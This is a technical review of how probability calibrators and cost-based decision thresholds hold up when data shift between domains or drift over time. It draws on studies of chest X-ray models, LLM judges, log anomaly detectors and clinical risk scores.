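In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two neural networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion). They trained the networks on the CheXpert collection of chest X-rays and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a different hospital system. They fitted one temperature per network and condition on 202 CheXpert images and used the same temperatures on MIMIC-CXR. They did not test a threshold based on how harmful each type of error is.

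| Network and condition | AUROC, original data | AUROC, new hospital | ECE at new hospital, unscaled | ECE at new hospital, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pneumothorax | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| ResNet, effusion | 0.932 | 0.855 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| DenseNet, pneumothorax | 0.935 | 0.810 | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| DenseNet, effusion | 0.926 | 0.853 | 0.100 | 0.105 |

Both networks ranked cases less well at the new hospital, so a change in disease frequency was not the only problem. The evidence is firmer for effusion than for pneumothorax, because ResNet's interval for pneumothorax, based on only 202 original images, ran from 0.809 to 0.989 and overlapped the interval at the new hospital.

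Heat maps suggest one reason DenseNet's pneumothorax AUROC dropped. The network relied on the upper right part of the lung in 15 of its 18 confident correct detections and in all eight of its confident false alarms. Zhang and colleagues think it had learned where pneumothorax tends to appear in CheXpert, where tubes placed on the right side are a common cause.

The temperatures fitted on CheXpert hardly changed the expected calibration error. Zhang and colleagues also found that the networks' confidence in their wrong answers rose in all four cases, which they treat as a danger of reusing a calibrator fitted on the source data. But the temperatures were all below 1, so they would have raised confidence in both right and wrong answers even if the data had not shifted.

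The ECE of 0.181 for effusion is large, but ResNet still ranked these cases fairly well, so fitting a calibrator with an intercept at the new hospital could probably reduce the error. The labels may have contributed to it, because the researchers counted uncertain findings as positive in CheXpert but excluded them from the MIMIC-CXR test, so a positive label had a slightly different meaning in each dataset.

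### Which failures a better calibrator could repair

The next table compares the cases. The last column assumes the operator has enough labelled examples from the new domain to fit a new calibrator.

| Test | Threshold | Likely main cause of failure | What a new calibrator could repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev in other languages | 95% accuracy promise | lower accuracy with little slack | little, since the ECE was already low |
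| Typing errors | 95% accuracy promise | lower accuracy with little slack | not the lost accuracy |
| Released detectors, hijack attacks | 1% false alarms | lost ranking | almost nothing |
| Language-model judge, hijack attacks | 1% false alarms | lower scores, some lost ranking | part of the misses |
| Larger Prompt Guard, jailbreaks | 1% false alarms | higher scores for harmless prompts | most of the excess false alarms |
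| Mixed prompt injections | default of 0.5 | weak ranking and an unusual class mix | the ECE, but few of the errors |
| AI-written text | tuned for balanced accuracy | mostly lost ranking | little overall, perhaps more in single domains |
| Chest X-rays | none | lost ranking and miscalibration | the ECE, but not the ranking |

None of these tests carried a cost-derived threshold to a new domain and measured the cost of the resulting decisions, so they are weaker evidence about that practice than the number of failures suggests. However, a detector that no longer ranks cases correctly will work badly for an operator at any threshold.

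A model can have a low F1 because its threshold is misplaced or because it separates the classes poorly. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found both problems in Jev when it compared the default threshold of 0.5 with thresholds tuned on 1,000 labelled examples. For jailbreak detection, tuning raised the threshold to 0.85 and F1 from 0.717 to 0.833. For telling void contract clauses from valid ones, 0.5 was already the best threshold on the tuning sample, and F1 stayed low because Jev separated the two kinds poorly, with an AUROC of 0.784.

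*Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) looked at requests where none of the offered options is right. The models Jev and Laya can return a probability for "none", and software rejects the request if that probability is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold on one task to catch as many of these requests as possible while rejecting at most 5 percent of answerable ones. They applied it to three other tasks, which gave 12 transfers for each model. For each model, the software rejected more than 5 percent of the answerable requests in six of the 12 transfers.

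Thresholds carried to new tasks rejected too many texts in some cases and too few in others. For Jev, the threshold from a task on encyclopedia topics was 0.06, and it made the software reject 69.3 percent of the answerable texts on a task about emotions. The threshold from the emotion task was 1.00, so it never rejected anything on other tasks. On a news task, fitting a new threshold to 80 labelled pairs of requests, one with the right option and one without, was enough to correct this. The new threshold caught 82.5 percent of the requests with no right option and rejected 3.3 percent of the answerable ones. On the emotion task with five options, even a threshold fitted to that task's own labels caught only 25.3 percent of the requests with no right option and rejected 7.8 percent of the answerable ones.

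## Adjusting the calibrator for a new domain

An operator can use the same cost-derived threshold τ* in every domain and fit a separate calibrator for each. The raw cut-off then differs between domains, because each calibrator maps a different score to τ*. In the storage example, the threshold of 0.25 corresponded to a raw cut-off between 0.40 and 0.70 before the calibrator was corrected for the smaller share of flaky failures. After the correction, the same threshold corresponds to a raw cut-off between 0.70 and 0.90.

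Much of the disagreement about global thresholds arises because some people mean τ* and others mean the raw cut-off. The costs determine τ*, so it can stay the same for years, while the raw cut-off has to change with the data. A team could instead keep the old calibrator and choose a new threshold on its scale for each site. The decisions would be the same, but the team would have to recalculate every site's threshold whenever the costs changed, and a probability of 0.30 would mean different things at different sites.

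The hard part is finding the right calibrator for a domain with few labels or none.

### Estimating the new class frequency without labels

Under label shift, the operator needs only the new share of positives, because the odds formula then corrects every probability. This share sometimes comes from an outside source, such as medical records. Godau and colleagues refitted their calibrators using the new class frequencies. With all errors weighted equally, this reduced the decision cost by an average of 25 percent on their 24 two-class tasks. The benefit was similar when they deliberately made the frequencies slightly wrong.

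Without such a source, the operator can use expectation-maximisation (EM) to estimate the share from scores on unlabelled target data. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) describes the procedure, which dates from 2002.

1. Start with the old share of positives as the estimate.
2. Correct the probability of every target case with the odds formula, using the current estimate as the new share.
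3. Average the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

After the storage fix, the team has 880 unlabelled runs, to which the old calibrator assigns probabilities of 0.02, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.70. EM's estimate of the share of positives starts at 15 percent, drops to 11.1, 8.8 and 7.4 percent in the first three rounds, and settles at the true share of 3.4 percent after about 30 rounds. Alexandari and colleagues prove that the likelihood EM maximises is concave, so EM cannot stop at a local maximum below the global one.

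The example is tidier than real data because its counts match the theory exactly. Across random batches of 880 runs, the estimate would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That is precise enough for most of the decisions here, because any estimate between 2.5 and 12.1 percent leads to the right action for every run.

EM requires probabilities that were calibrated on the source. Alexandari and colleagues found that temperature scaling often left these probabilities too high or too low on average, and that adding an intercept for each class, which they call bias-corrected temperature scaling, fixed this. With two classes, this method is the sigmoid calibrator applied to the log-odds. They also recommend starting EM from the average calibrated prediction on the source instead of the share of positive labels there. If the calibrator is off on average, the two differ, and EM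 started from the label share will estimate a shift even when nothing has changed.

Black-box shift learning uses the classifier's error rates, so it doesn't need calibrated probabilities. In the first batch, the rule flagged 76.7 percent of the flaky runs and 15.9 percent of the persistent ones. It flags 18.0 percent of the new batch. If q is the flaky share of the new batch, then 0.767q + 0.159(1 − q) = 0.180, so q is again 3.4 percent. In tests on images, Alexandari and colleagues found that EM with bias-corrected calibration generally did better than this method and a refined version of it. In *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift*, Jeong, An and colleagues (2026) train a second, calibrated classifier solely to estimate the class frequencies, then use its estimates to adapt the main classifier.

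### When the shift is of another kind

EM always treats a change in the scores as label shift. But the same 880 scores could come from a change in the mix of runs, with the flaky share at each score staying the same. The overall flaky share would then be 11.1 percent, the average of the old probabilities, and the team should keep its old calibrator.

The two explanations lead to different actions only for the 114 runs with an old probability of 0.30. For these runs, the team loses 78 if it keeps the old calibrator and the change was a label shift, and about 23 if it applies EM and the flaky shares at each score had not changed. If these are the only two possibilities, EM is the better choice unless the team puts the chance of label shift below about 23 percent.

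Under label shift, the new distribution of scores must be a mixture of the two classes' old score distributions. A poor fit to every such mixture rules out label shift, but a good fit to one does not prove it, as the earlier example of two targets with identical scores showed.

### Estimating the calibration error as well

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, use the new class frequencies to estimate calibration error on the target without labels. For each bin of predictions, they estimate the frequency of positives as

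(source cases that are positive and in the bin ÷ all source cases) × (new share of positives ÷ old share) ÷ (share of target cases in the bin)

For the runs with an old probability of 0.30, this gives 0.045 × (0.034/0.15) ÷ (114/880) = 0.079, the correct figure. Their method then picks the temperature that minimises the estimated calibration error on the target. In tests on photographs and product reviews with simulated label shift, its calibration error was lower than or about the same as that of the best competing method.

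The estimated frequencies are more useful than the temperature to an operator with one threshold. After the storage fix, an old probability of 0.50 should become 0.17, and no temperature can make that change. The team can see from the estimated frequency of 0.079 that the group has fallen below the threshold. The same estimate could also help fit a calibrator with an intercept.

### EM with typed decision models

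Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested thresholds under pure label shift. They resampled labelled test sets from five tasks to match 50 sets of class frequencies fixed in advance, and compared Jev with DeBERTa, a smaller language model they trained on each task. Software accepted answers whose probability passed a threshold chosen to accept 80 percent of cases in the original data. The researchers measured how much the shift raised the error rate among accepted answers.

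On financial sentiment, the increase was 2.5 percentage points larger for Jev than for DeBERTa. The difference was not significant on the other four tasks. Even the 2.5-point difference is tentative, because the researchers had used that test set in earlier checks, and five other collections of 50 shifts gave differences between 0.6 and 2.3 points. Jev's error rate before the shift was much larger than the increase. In a separate run of 200 shifts on the same task, its error rate among accepted answers rose only from 20.5 to 20.9 percent on average, while DeBERTa's was 7.9 percent on the original test set.

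They then applied EM to Jev. Jev has no training data for these tasks, so they used its average prediction on unlabelled development cases as the starting share. EM reduced Jev's ECE under shift by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, and made no significant difference on the other three tasks. When they started from the true class frequencies instead, EM increased ECE on both financial sentiment and hate speech, which is consistent with what Alexandari and colleagues' argument implies for a model whose average prediction is wrong.

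Using labelled data from before the shift reduced calibration error much more than EM alone. Over 200 shifts on hate speech, the average ECE was 0.271 with no correction and 0.254 with EM. Bias-corrected temperature scaling on labelled development cases, followed by EM, reduced it to 0.071. Most of Jev's error on this task was ordinary miscalibration, which EM is not designed to fix. EM also cannot correct a probability of exactly zero, because multiplying zero leaves it unchanged. Jev gave the right option a probability of zero in 0.4 to 7 percent of test cases, depending on the task.

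The experiment was the best case for EM because the resampling guaranteed label shift. It does not show how EM would affect decision cost, since Iqbal and colleagues chose their thresholds to accept a fixed share of cases.

### Weighting the source data under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the operator can use importance weighting, which gives more weight to the labelled source cases that resemble the target. The weights w are the density ratios described earlier. To estimate them, the operator trains a classifier to distinguish unlabelled target inputs from source inputs. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives an input probability c of coming from the target, the input's weight is c/(1 − c). The operator then fits the calibrator by minimising the weighted log loss. With the right weights, this is equivalent to fitting it on labelled target cases, apart from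 sampling error.

In the earlier example of two workloads, analytics grew from 50 to 90 percent of the runs assigned a probability of 0.20. Weighting analytics runs by 1.8 and payments runs by 0.2 gives the correct flaky share for the new mix, 0.08.

Unequal weights make the labels less informative. The effective sample size measures the loss:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

In this example, 100 labelled runs are equivalent to about 61 equally weighted ones. If analytics had made up only 10 percent of the source, the weights would be 9 and 0.11, and the same 100 runs would be equivalent to about 12.

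The weights must come from inputs that distinguish the workloads. If the team calculates them from the scores alone, all runs with the same score get the same weight, and the flaky share at that score stays at 0.20. Weighting by score can help a smooth calibrator of the wrong shape fit better where the target's scores are common, but it cannot correct for a change in the mix of inputs among runs with the same score.

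### Choosing temperatures for new domains

Several methods use temperature scaling for covariate shift. *TransCal*, from *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020), is for models already adapted to a new domain without labels. The paper finds that these models become more accurate but less well calibrated. TransCal chooses a temperature using importance weights, with adjustments to reduce the bias and variance they introduce. *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* instead estimates the model's accuracy on the new domain and adjusts its confidence to match, which worked better than importance weighting on several standard datasets.

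*Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) groups the calibration images by their features and fits one temperature per cluster. A variant predicts the temperature from a cluster's average features. Per-cluster temperatures could separate the two workloads. A temperature of 0.47 turns a probability of 0.20 into 0.05 for analytics, and one of 2.24 turns it into 0.35 for payments, but no temperature can move a probability across 0.5.

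That limit probably explains why cluster-level temperature scaling failed in the SCOUT study. On later data, Zhu and colleagues report a decision cost of 748.9 with this method and 765.4 with the raw scores. In the three transfers to other workloads and versions, the two costs were within 1 percent of each other. The raw scores look like those of the balanced-class scorer described earlier, which needs a raw cut-off of about 0.505. With a threshold of 0.128, no temperature can produce that cut-off, however many clusters there are.

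### SCOUT's overlap-aware procedure

Zhu and colleagues designed a procedure that uses labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases to choose a calibrator for a new domain.

1. Score the source calibration cases and the target cases.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish source scores from target scores, convert its outputs into importance weights, and cap the largest weights.
3. Compute the effective sample size. If it is low, or if the source and target scores are too easy to tell apart, give every source case the same weight.
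4. Split the source calibration set repeatedly. For each candidate calibrator, fit it on one part and measure the decision cost at τ* on the other.
5. Choose the calibrator with the lowest value of μ + κσ, where μ is its average cost, σ is the standard deviation of that cost across splits, and κ sets the penalty for instability.
6. Refit the chosen calibrator on the whole source calibration set.

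When the calibration set is small or the domains overlap poorly, the procedure also excludes flexible calibrators such as isotonic regression. The next table gives the procedure's decision costs, the lowest cost of any single calibrator, and the costs when Zhu and colleagues removed one of the safeguards.

| Test | Full procedure | Best single calibrator | Weighting always on | Isotonic always allowed |
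|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 496.9 | 496.9 (isotonic) | 496.9 | 496.9 |
| New workloads | 839.3 | 839.3 (beta) | 1,004.5 | 870.5 |
| Version 8 to 7.5 | 930.5 | 930.5 (beta) | 930.5 | 930.5 |
| Version 7 to 8 | 875.5 | 867.9 (Venn-Abers) | not reported | not reported |

Choosing the calibrator by its decision cost on the source data matched the best calibrator in three of the four tests and came close in the fourth. Its total decision cost over the four tests was 3,142, compared with 3,242 for always using isotonic regression and 3,492 for always using the sigmoid. This was 3 percent lower than always using isotonic regression, which a team could have identified as the better fixed choice only after the tests.

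Forced weighting raised the cost for new workloads by 20 percent. The resulting cost of 1,004.5 and ECE of 0.062 exactly match those of the calibration tree used alone, so the weights may have raised the cost by making the tree look like the best candidate in steps 4 and 5. In any case, weights based on scores could not have provided information about how flakiness differed between workloads.

Removing the safeguards made a difference in only one of the three tests where Zhu and colleagues tried it, and all four tests used the same simulator. The safeguards are reasonable precautions, but their settings may not suit other systems.

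### Recalibrating language models that grade answers

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tests many of these corrections on real changes of task. Language models act as judges, estimating the probability that another model's answer is correct. The study covers 1,176 transfers from one task to another, with 13 judges and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summarisation.

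The main experiment has 448 transfers. For each, the researchers fitted calibrators on 24 labelled answers from the source task and tested them on 24 answers from the target. They also fitted calibrators on 16 other labelled answers from the target. A transfer counts as harmful if it gave a worse Brier score than the judge's original probabilities.

| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Harmful transfers |
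|---|---|---|
| Temperature from the source | −0.147 | 13% |
| Sigmoid from the source | −0.052 | 34% |
| Sigmoid with importance weights | −0.052 | 34% |
| Sigmoid followed by EM | +0.023 | 49% |
| Sigmoid from 16 target labels | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature from 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% |

Sixteen target labels helped more than any correction fitted on a single source task. The intervals for the harm rate are wide, from 0 to 24 percent for the best method and from 18 to 48 percent for the source sigmoid. But target temperature scaling also had a low harm rate, 5 percent, when the judges graded answers from a different model.

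EM failed because the changes of task were not label shifts. In a control experiment with a true label shift, it reduced the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, compared with 0.173 when the true class frequencies were used. Importance weighting worked in a separate control experiment, where it reduced the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as low as with the true weights.

On the real transfers, weighting made no difference because the source and target questions barely overlapped. A classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 1.0. The capped weights were nearly equal, so the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. A high effective sample size can therefore mean either that the domains are similar or that they have so little in common that no source case gets extra weight. An operator who uses importance weighting also needs to check how easily a classifier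 can tell the domains apart, as SCOUT's procedure does.

Better probabilities did not always lead to better decisions. In a separate test, the researchers fitted a sigmoid on all the tasks except the one being tested and accepted an answer if its probability was at least 0.5. The share of answers accepted fell from 74 percent with the original probabilities to 37 percent with the sigmoid, and the average decision cost rose from 0.507 to 0.728. Temperature scaling would not have changed any of the original decisions at this threshold, so its good Brier scores are not evidence that it would reduce the decision cost.

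### Moving the threshold to match the target's scores

Some methods use the target's unlabelled scores to move the threshold instead of adjusting the calibrator. Betthauser, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Lev-3B* with a typed decision model that detects anomalies in computer logs. They chose the threshold that maximised the average F1 on logs from three supercomputers, then applied it to 115,013 sessions from HDFS, a distributed file system whose logs they had kept out of training.

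With the default threshold of 0.5, F1 on HDFS was 43.32 percent. Carrying over the tuned threshold reduced it to 28.37 percent. The threshold was then aligned so that the share of sessions flagged on HDFS matched the average share flagged on the three supercomputers. This reduced F1 further, to 18.20 percent.

Alignment did so badly because anomalies were much rarer in the HDFS data than in the development data. In the pooled development data from the supercomputers, 17.9 percent of sessions were anomalous, compared with about 2.9 percent of HDFS sessions, judging by the paper's calibration figures. If the aligned threshold flagged 18 percent of HDFS sessions, F1 could not have exceeded about 28 percent even if it had caught every anomaly. Matching the share of flagged cases assumes that positives are equally common in both domains, and operators need to question that assumption most.

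Two milder adjustments came within 0.3 points of the default: moving the tuned threshold a quarter of the way towards the aligned one, and matching the centre and spread of the scores. Moving the threshold halfway gave an F1 of 41.02, and three quarters of the way gave 34.42. For Jev, almost any adjustment helped, but its F1 only rose from 5.65 to at most 11.87. Better thresholds could not have solved the main problem, because Lev-3B gave about 62 percent of the HDFS anomalies a probability of 0.1 or less.

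The result is a reason to be wary of tuned thresholds and of matching score distributions. It provides little evidence about cost-derived thresholds, since neither 0.5 nor the tuned threshold came from costs. More elaborate alignment may do better. In *Leveraging Shared Feature Representation in Cross-Domain Alignment of Decision Thresholds*, Gal, Thakur and colleagues (2025) learn features shared by hospital records from different domains and report that this brings the domains' thresholds closer together.

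### Updating the calibrator with a few target labels

With some labelled target cases, the operator can correct the old calibrator without assuming a particular kind of shift. The operator has three options, each needing more labels than the last.

| Update | What it can correct | What it cannot correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | a new class frequency, or probabilities that are all too high or too low | probabilities that are too extreme or too close together |
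| Intercept and slope | these errors too | errors that follow a different pattern in different parts of the scale |
| Whole map | any relationship the new calibrator can represent | a loss of ranking quality |

**Updating the intercept** means adding one constant, δ, to the log-odds of every old probability. With the best δ, the corrected probabilities of the labelled cases add up to the number of positives among them. After the storage fix, the right value is ln 0.2 = −1.61. If the team labels 200 random runs, about 7 of which will be flaky, its estimate of δ will have a standard error of about 0.42. Any value between −1.95 and −0.25 gives the right actions.

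The team will almost certainly stop rerunning the group with an old probability of 0.30. But it also has about a one in five chance of stopping reruns for the group at 0.70, whose true risk of 0.32 is only slightly above the threshold. That mistake would cost 12 over the 880 runs. EM on all 880 unlabelled runs is about as precise as using labels for 150 randomly chosen runs, but only if the label-shift assumption holds.

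**Updating the slope** as well as the intercept is useful when the classifier separates the classes less clearly in the new domain. If scores in each class are normally distributed with the same variance, halving the distance between the class averages halves the correct slope. Updating only the intercept would then leave high probabilities too high and low ones too low. The slope is harder to estimate because the labeled cases must cover a range of scores. When positives are rare, most randomly sampled cases have low scores, and a small error in the slope estimated from them becomes a larger error at high scores.

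In the experiment with 16 labels per task, a target temperature, which changes only the slope, did slightly better than a target sigmoid, which changes both slope and intercept. This shows the advantage of fitting fewer parameters. However, when the main change is in class frequency, the one parameter to update should be the intercept rather than the temperature.

**Replacing the whole map** discards what the old calibrator learned. Isotonic regression needs hundreds of labels near the threshold to place the cut-off well, as shown earlier, so this option suits a large new site better than a small one. It is sensible to start by adjusting only the intercept and to add parameters only if they reduce the cost on held-out labelled target cases.

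### How many labels settle the decision at the threshold

The operator may not need a new calibrator if the cases near the old cut-off still get the right action. To check, the operator can label n cases with scores close to the cut-off and compare their share of positives with τ*. If the true frequency of positives is r, the observed share has variance r(1 − r)/n. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) apply the same binomial formula to bins of predictions in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*.

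A test at the 5 percent level has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if

n = [1.96 × √(τ*(1 − τ*)) + 0.84 × √(r(1 − r))]² / (r − τ*)²

For the flaky-failure threshold of 0.128, with costs of 1, 8 and 0.15, this gives the following numbers.

| Distance from τ* | Labels if r is above τ* | Labels if r is below τ* | Loss per run from the wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 60 | 0.90 |
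| 0.05 | 380 | 310 | 0.45 |
| 0.02 | 2,300 | 2,100 | 0.18 |

Halving the distance between the frequency and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of labels needed and halves the loss per run. If each label costs as much as one wasted rerun, and the current action is wrong, detecting a frequency 0.10 above the threshold recovers the cost of the labels after about 110 more runs near the cut-off. For a frequency only 0.02 above, this takes about 12,600 runs, so a small site may reasonably leave such a difference unresolved.

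These counts include only cases near the cut-off. If a tenth of all runs score in that range, labelling runs at random would require ten times as many labels. The operator knows the scores in advance, so it can select runs by score and label fewer of them. The operator should report the shares just above and just below the cut-off separately, since the frequency may change within the range.

The team must also rerun some failures that its rule would escalate. Otherwise it will have no labels from below the cut-off and will not notice if those failures become worth rerunning.

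## Detecting calibration drift and updating the model

A team can use a few hundred labels from near the cut-off to check whether its decisions were right in the weeks those labels cover. After that, the classifier, calibrator and threshold may stay the same for years while the cases change. The resulting calibration drift makes the decision wrong for every case whose true frequency crosses τ*.

### What each change does at the threshold

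Two numbers commonly summarise drift. The operator fits a logistic regression to recent labelled cases, using the log-odds z of the calibrated probability as the only input:

log-odds of a positive = a + b × z

If the probabilities are still right, the calibration intercept a is 0 and the calibration slope b is 1. With a slope of 1, a negative intercept means all the probabilities are too high. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that predicts a risk of nearly 100 percent for a group of patients when only 75 percent of them have the outcome.

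In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) attribute drift to changes in population, practice and measurement. The next table shows how such changes would affect the flaky-failure system, which has a threshold of 0.128 and started with 12.55 percent flaky failures. The last row assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the midpoint between the two classes does not move.

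| Change | Intercept | Slope | True frequency at an old probability of 0.128 | At an old probability of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaky share falls to 5% (label shift) | −1.00 | 1 | 0.051 | 0.27 |
| New practice halves every failure's odds of being flaky | −0.69 | 1 | 0.068 | 0.33 |
| New sensor adds 0.5 to every log-odds | −0.50 | 1 | 0.082 | 0.38 |
| Noisier inputs cut the slope by 30% | −0.58 | 0.70 | 0.127 | 0.36 |

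Noisier inputs make the scores less predictive, which moves every risk towards the base rate. This has little effect at a threshold of 0.128, which is already close to the base rate, but a team with a threshold of 0.50 would have to move its cut-off a long way.

A change in case mix can show up in different ways. If the model gives the right probability for every input, the change doesn't affect the calibration intercept or slope, though a more uniform group of patients still lowers the AUROC. If groups with different outcome frequencies share a score, as the analytics and payments failures did, the observed frequency at that score moves towards that of the growing group.

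A measurement change can be as simple as consulting more sources. *Split the Labor* analyses systems that count how many sources support a conclusion. Suppose a source supports a true conclusion 90 percent of the time and a false one 20 percent of the time, and a fifth of conclusions are true. If two out of three sources support a conclusion, the probability that it is true is 0.39, but if two out of six do, the probability is 0.001. A fixed cut-off of two supporting sources treats these cases the same, so the probability it corresponds to changes as the system consults more sources.

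### Evidence from models left in service

Davis, Lasko and colleagues trained seven models on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on patients from each of the next nine years (*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, 2017). All seven continued to rank patients about as well, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. The incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 percent over the period. Under label shift, this fall would lower the intercept by 0.23 and reduce an old probability of 0.128 to 0.104.

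The overestimation kept growing for the regression models but stayed small for the random forest and the neural network. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) also studied deaths within 30 days of admission, and found that a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients drifted about as little as the random forest. The choice between regression and machine learning therefore does not fully explain the difference.

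EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average prediction rose from 5.6 to 7.6 percent, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. The AUROC showed no steady decline. Pure label shift cannot produce this pattern, because fewer deaths would have meant lower scores on average. Better anaesthesia and surgery may explain why more patients survived even though they looked riskier. Expectation-maximisation treats higher scores as a sign of more positives, so it would probably have raised probabilities that were already too high.

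Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which their models and thresholds did not change. Each cell below gives the values at validation, in the first six months of use, and after that.

| System | AUROC | Slope | Intercept | Usual delay of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 | 1 to 3 days |
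| B, sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 | 3 to 14 days |
| C, outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| D, outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 | 7 to 30 days |

In systems A and B, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, although the AUROC had barely changed. A team that watched only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late. In system D, the AUROC fell by 0.07, and recalibration cannot reverse that drop.

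Class frequency explains little of this drift. The share of positives in system A stayed between 8.7 and 9.1 percent, and a change across that whole range would shift the intercept by only 0.05. In systems A and B, a falling slope was most strongly associated with missing inputs, especially recent vital signs and laboratory results that had not arrived when the model ran. The evidence comes from four systems and does not prove that missing inputs caused the drift.

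The operator also can't determine from the intercept and slope alone whether to act on patients at the threshold, because the answer depends on how the intercept was estimated. Suppose system A had a threshold of 0.128. If its last intercept and slope were estimated jointly, patients with a predicted risk of 0.128 have a true risk of about 0.15, and acting is right. If the intercept was instead estimated with the slope fixed at 1, as many researchers do, their true risk is roughly 0.10, and acting is wrong. Counting the positives among patients with predicted risks near the threshold avoids this ambiguity.

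In *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data*, Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025) divided data from 15 of a drug company's laboratory assays into five successive periods. In the main test, they trained neural networks on the first three periods, fitted calibrators on the fourth and tested on the fifth. Sigmoid scaling or Venn-Abers prediction reduced calibration error in 4 of 7 assays that looked for activity against a specific target, and in 4 of 8 that measured general properties such as solubility. In the rest, calibration stayed the same or got worse. The calibrators helped less when the molecules in the last period differed more from those in the fourth, so a calibrator fitted on recent data can still fail if the data keep changing. Similarly, the forecasting system in *Split the Labor* used a calibrator from an earlier period, which failed to correct later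 predictions that were too low.

### What to track

| Quantity | Needs labels | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positives just above and just below the raw cut-off | yes | wrong actions near the threshold | errors elsewhere on the scale |
| Calibration intercept and slope | yes | broad drift | the direction of the error at τ* |
| Decision cost compared with both constant policies | yes | a system that no longer pays for itself | the cause |
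| AUROC | yes | lost ranking | probabilities that are all too high or too low |
| Score distribution and share of cases acted on | no | sudden changes in the inputs | changes in what a score means |
| Missing and late inputs | no | broken or altered data feeds | the effect on risk |
| Share of cases from each site or workload | no | a new case mix | changes within a site or workload |

The probabilities can become wrong even when the score distribution stays the same. Suppose a scheduler starts sending reruns to the same overloaded machine as the original test. The measurements taken before each failure look the same, so the scores and the share of failures that are rerun don't change. But fewer reruns pass, and the frequency of flaky failures at the cut-off may drop from 0.128 to 0.06.

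A change in the action rate is worth investigating, but it can have more than one cause. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, a sepsis model at one hospital produced 43 percent more alerts, and the hospital temporarily switched it off. The increase could have come from more sepsis or more false alarms, and the hospital could tell which only by checking patients' outcomes.

Statistical tests without labels have the same limit. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) estimates each prediction's chance of being right from signals such as the model's confidence, then tests whether the average chance is lower on new, unlabelled data than on the original test data by more than a set margin. On satellite images, the method detected every drop in accuracy of more than 3 percent. But the estimated chances must be calibrated on the new data, which Pouget and colleagues say is impossible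 without assumptions about how the data differ. The test also tracks accuracy, which counts all errors equally even when some are more serious than others.

### How long a window to use

A longer window gives a more precise estimate, but it takes longer to fill with cases from after the change. Suppose the team gets 40 labels a week from failures just above the cut-off. Detecting a drop in the flaky share of these failures from 0.128 to 0.078 takes about 310 labels, or eight weeks. Detecting a drop to 0.028 takes about 60 labels, or a week and a half. Kopanitsa found that shorter windows gave noisier estimates, especially for the systems with fewer cases, but calibration and AUROC still declined in the same order.

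Estimates for the whole scale need many cases too. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer class, which for flaky failures means 800 to 1,600 failed runs. With 800 runs, the intercept's standard error is about 0.11. A shift of 0.23, the size implied by the fall in kidney injuries, would be about two standard errors.

Testing repeatedly also produces false alarms. A team that runs a 5 percent test on a fresh batch every week has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A sequential test limits this risk even if the team checks the result after every label. To check whether failures just above the cut-off are still worth rerunning, the team starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.078/0.128 = 0.61 for each flaky failure and by 0.922/0.872 = 1.057 for each persistent one.

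If the true share has stayed at 0.128 or higher, the product has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. If the share was 0.078 from the start of the test, the product reaches 20 after about 240 labels on average.

This test takes far longer to detect a drop that follows a good period, because the product shrinks during that period. If the share is 0.15 for the first 500 labels, the product falls to about a millionth. Resetting the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1 fixes this, but false alarms will then eventually occur. Another option is adaptive windowing (ADWIN), which compares the older and newer parts of a window and discards the older part when they differ.

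### Labels that arrive late

Labels arrive late, which adds to the time needed to fill the window. For system C in Kopanitsa's study, a diagnosis took two to eight weeks to confirm, so even a perfect monitor would have lagged by that long.

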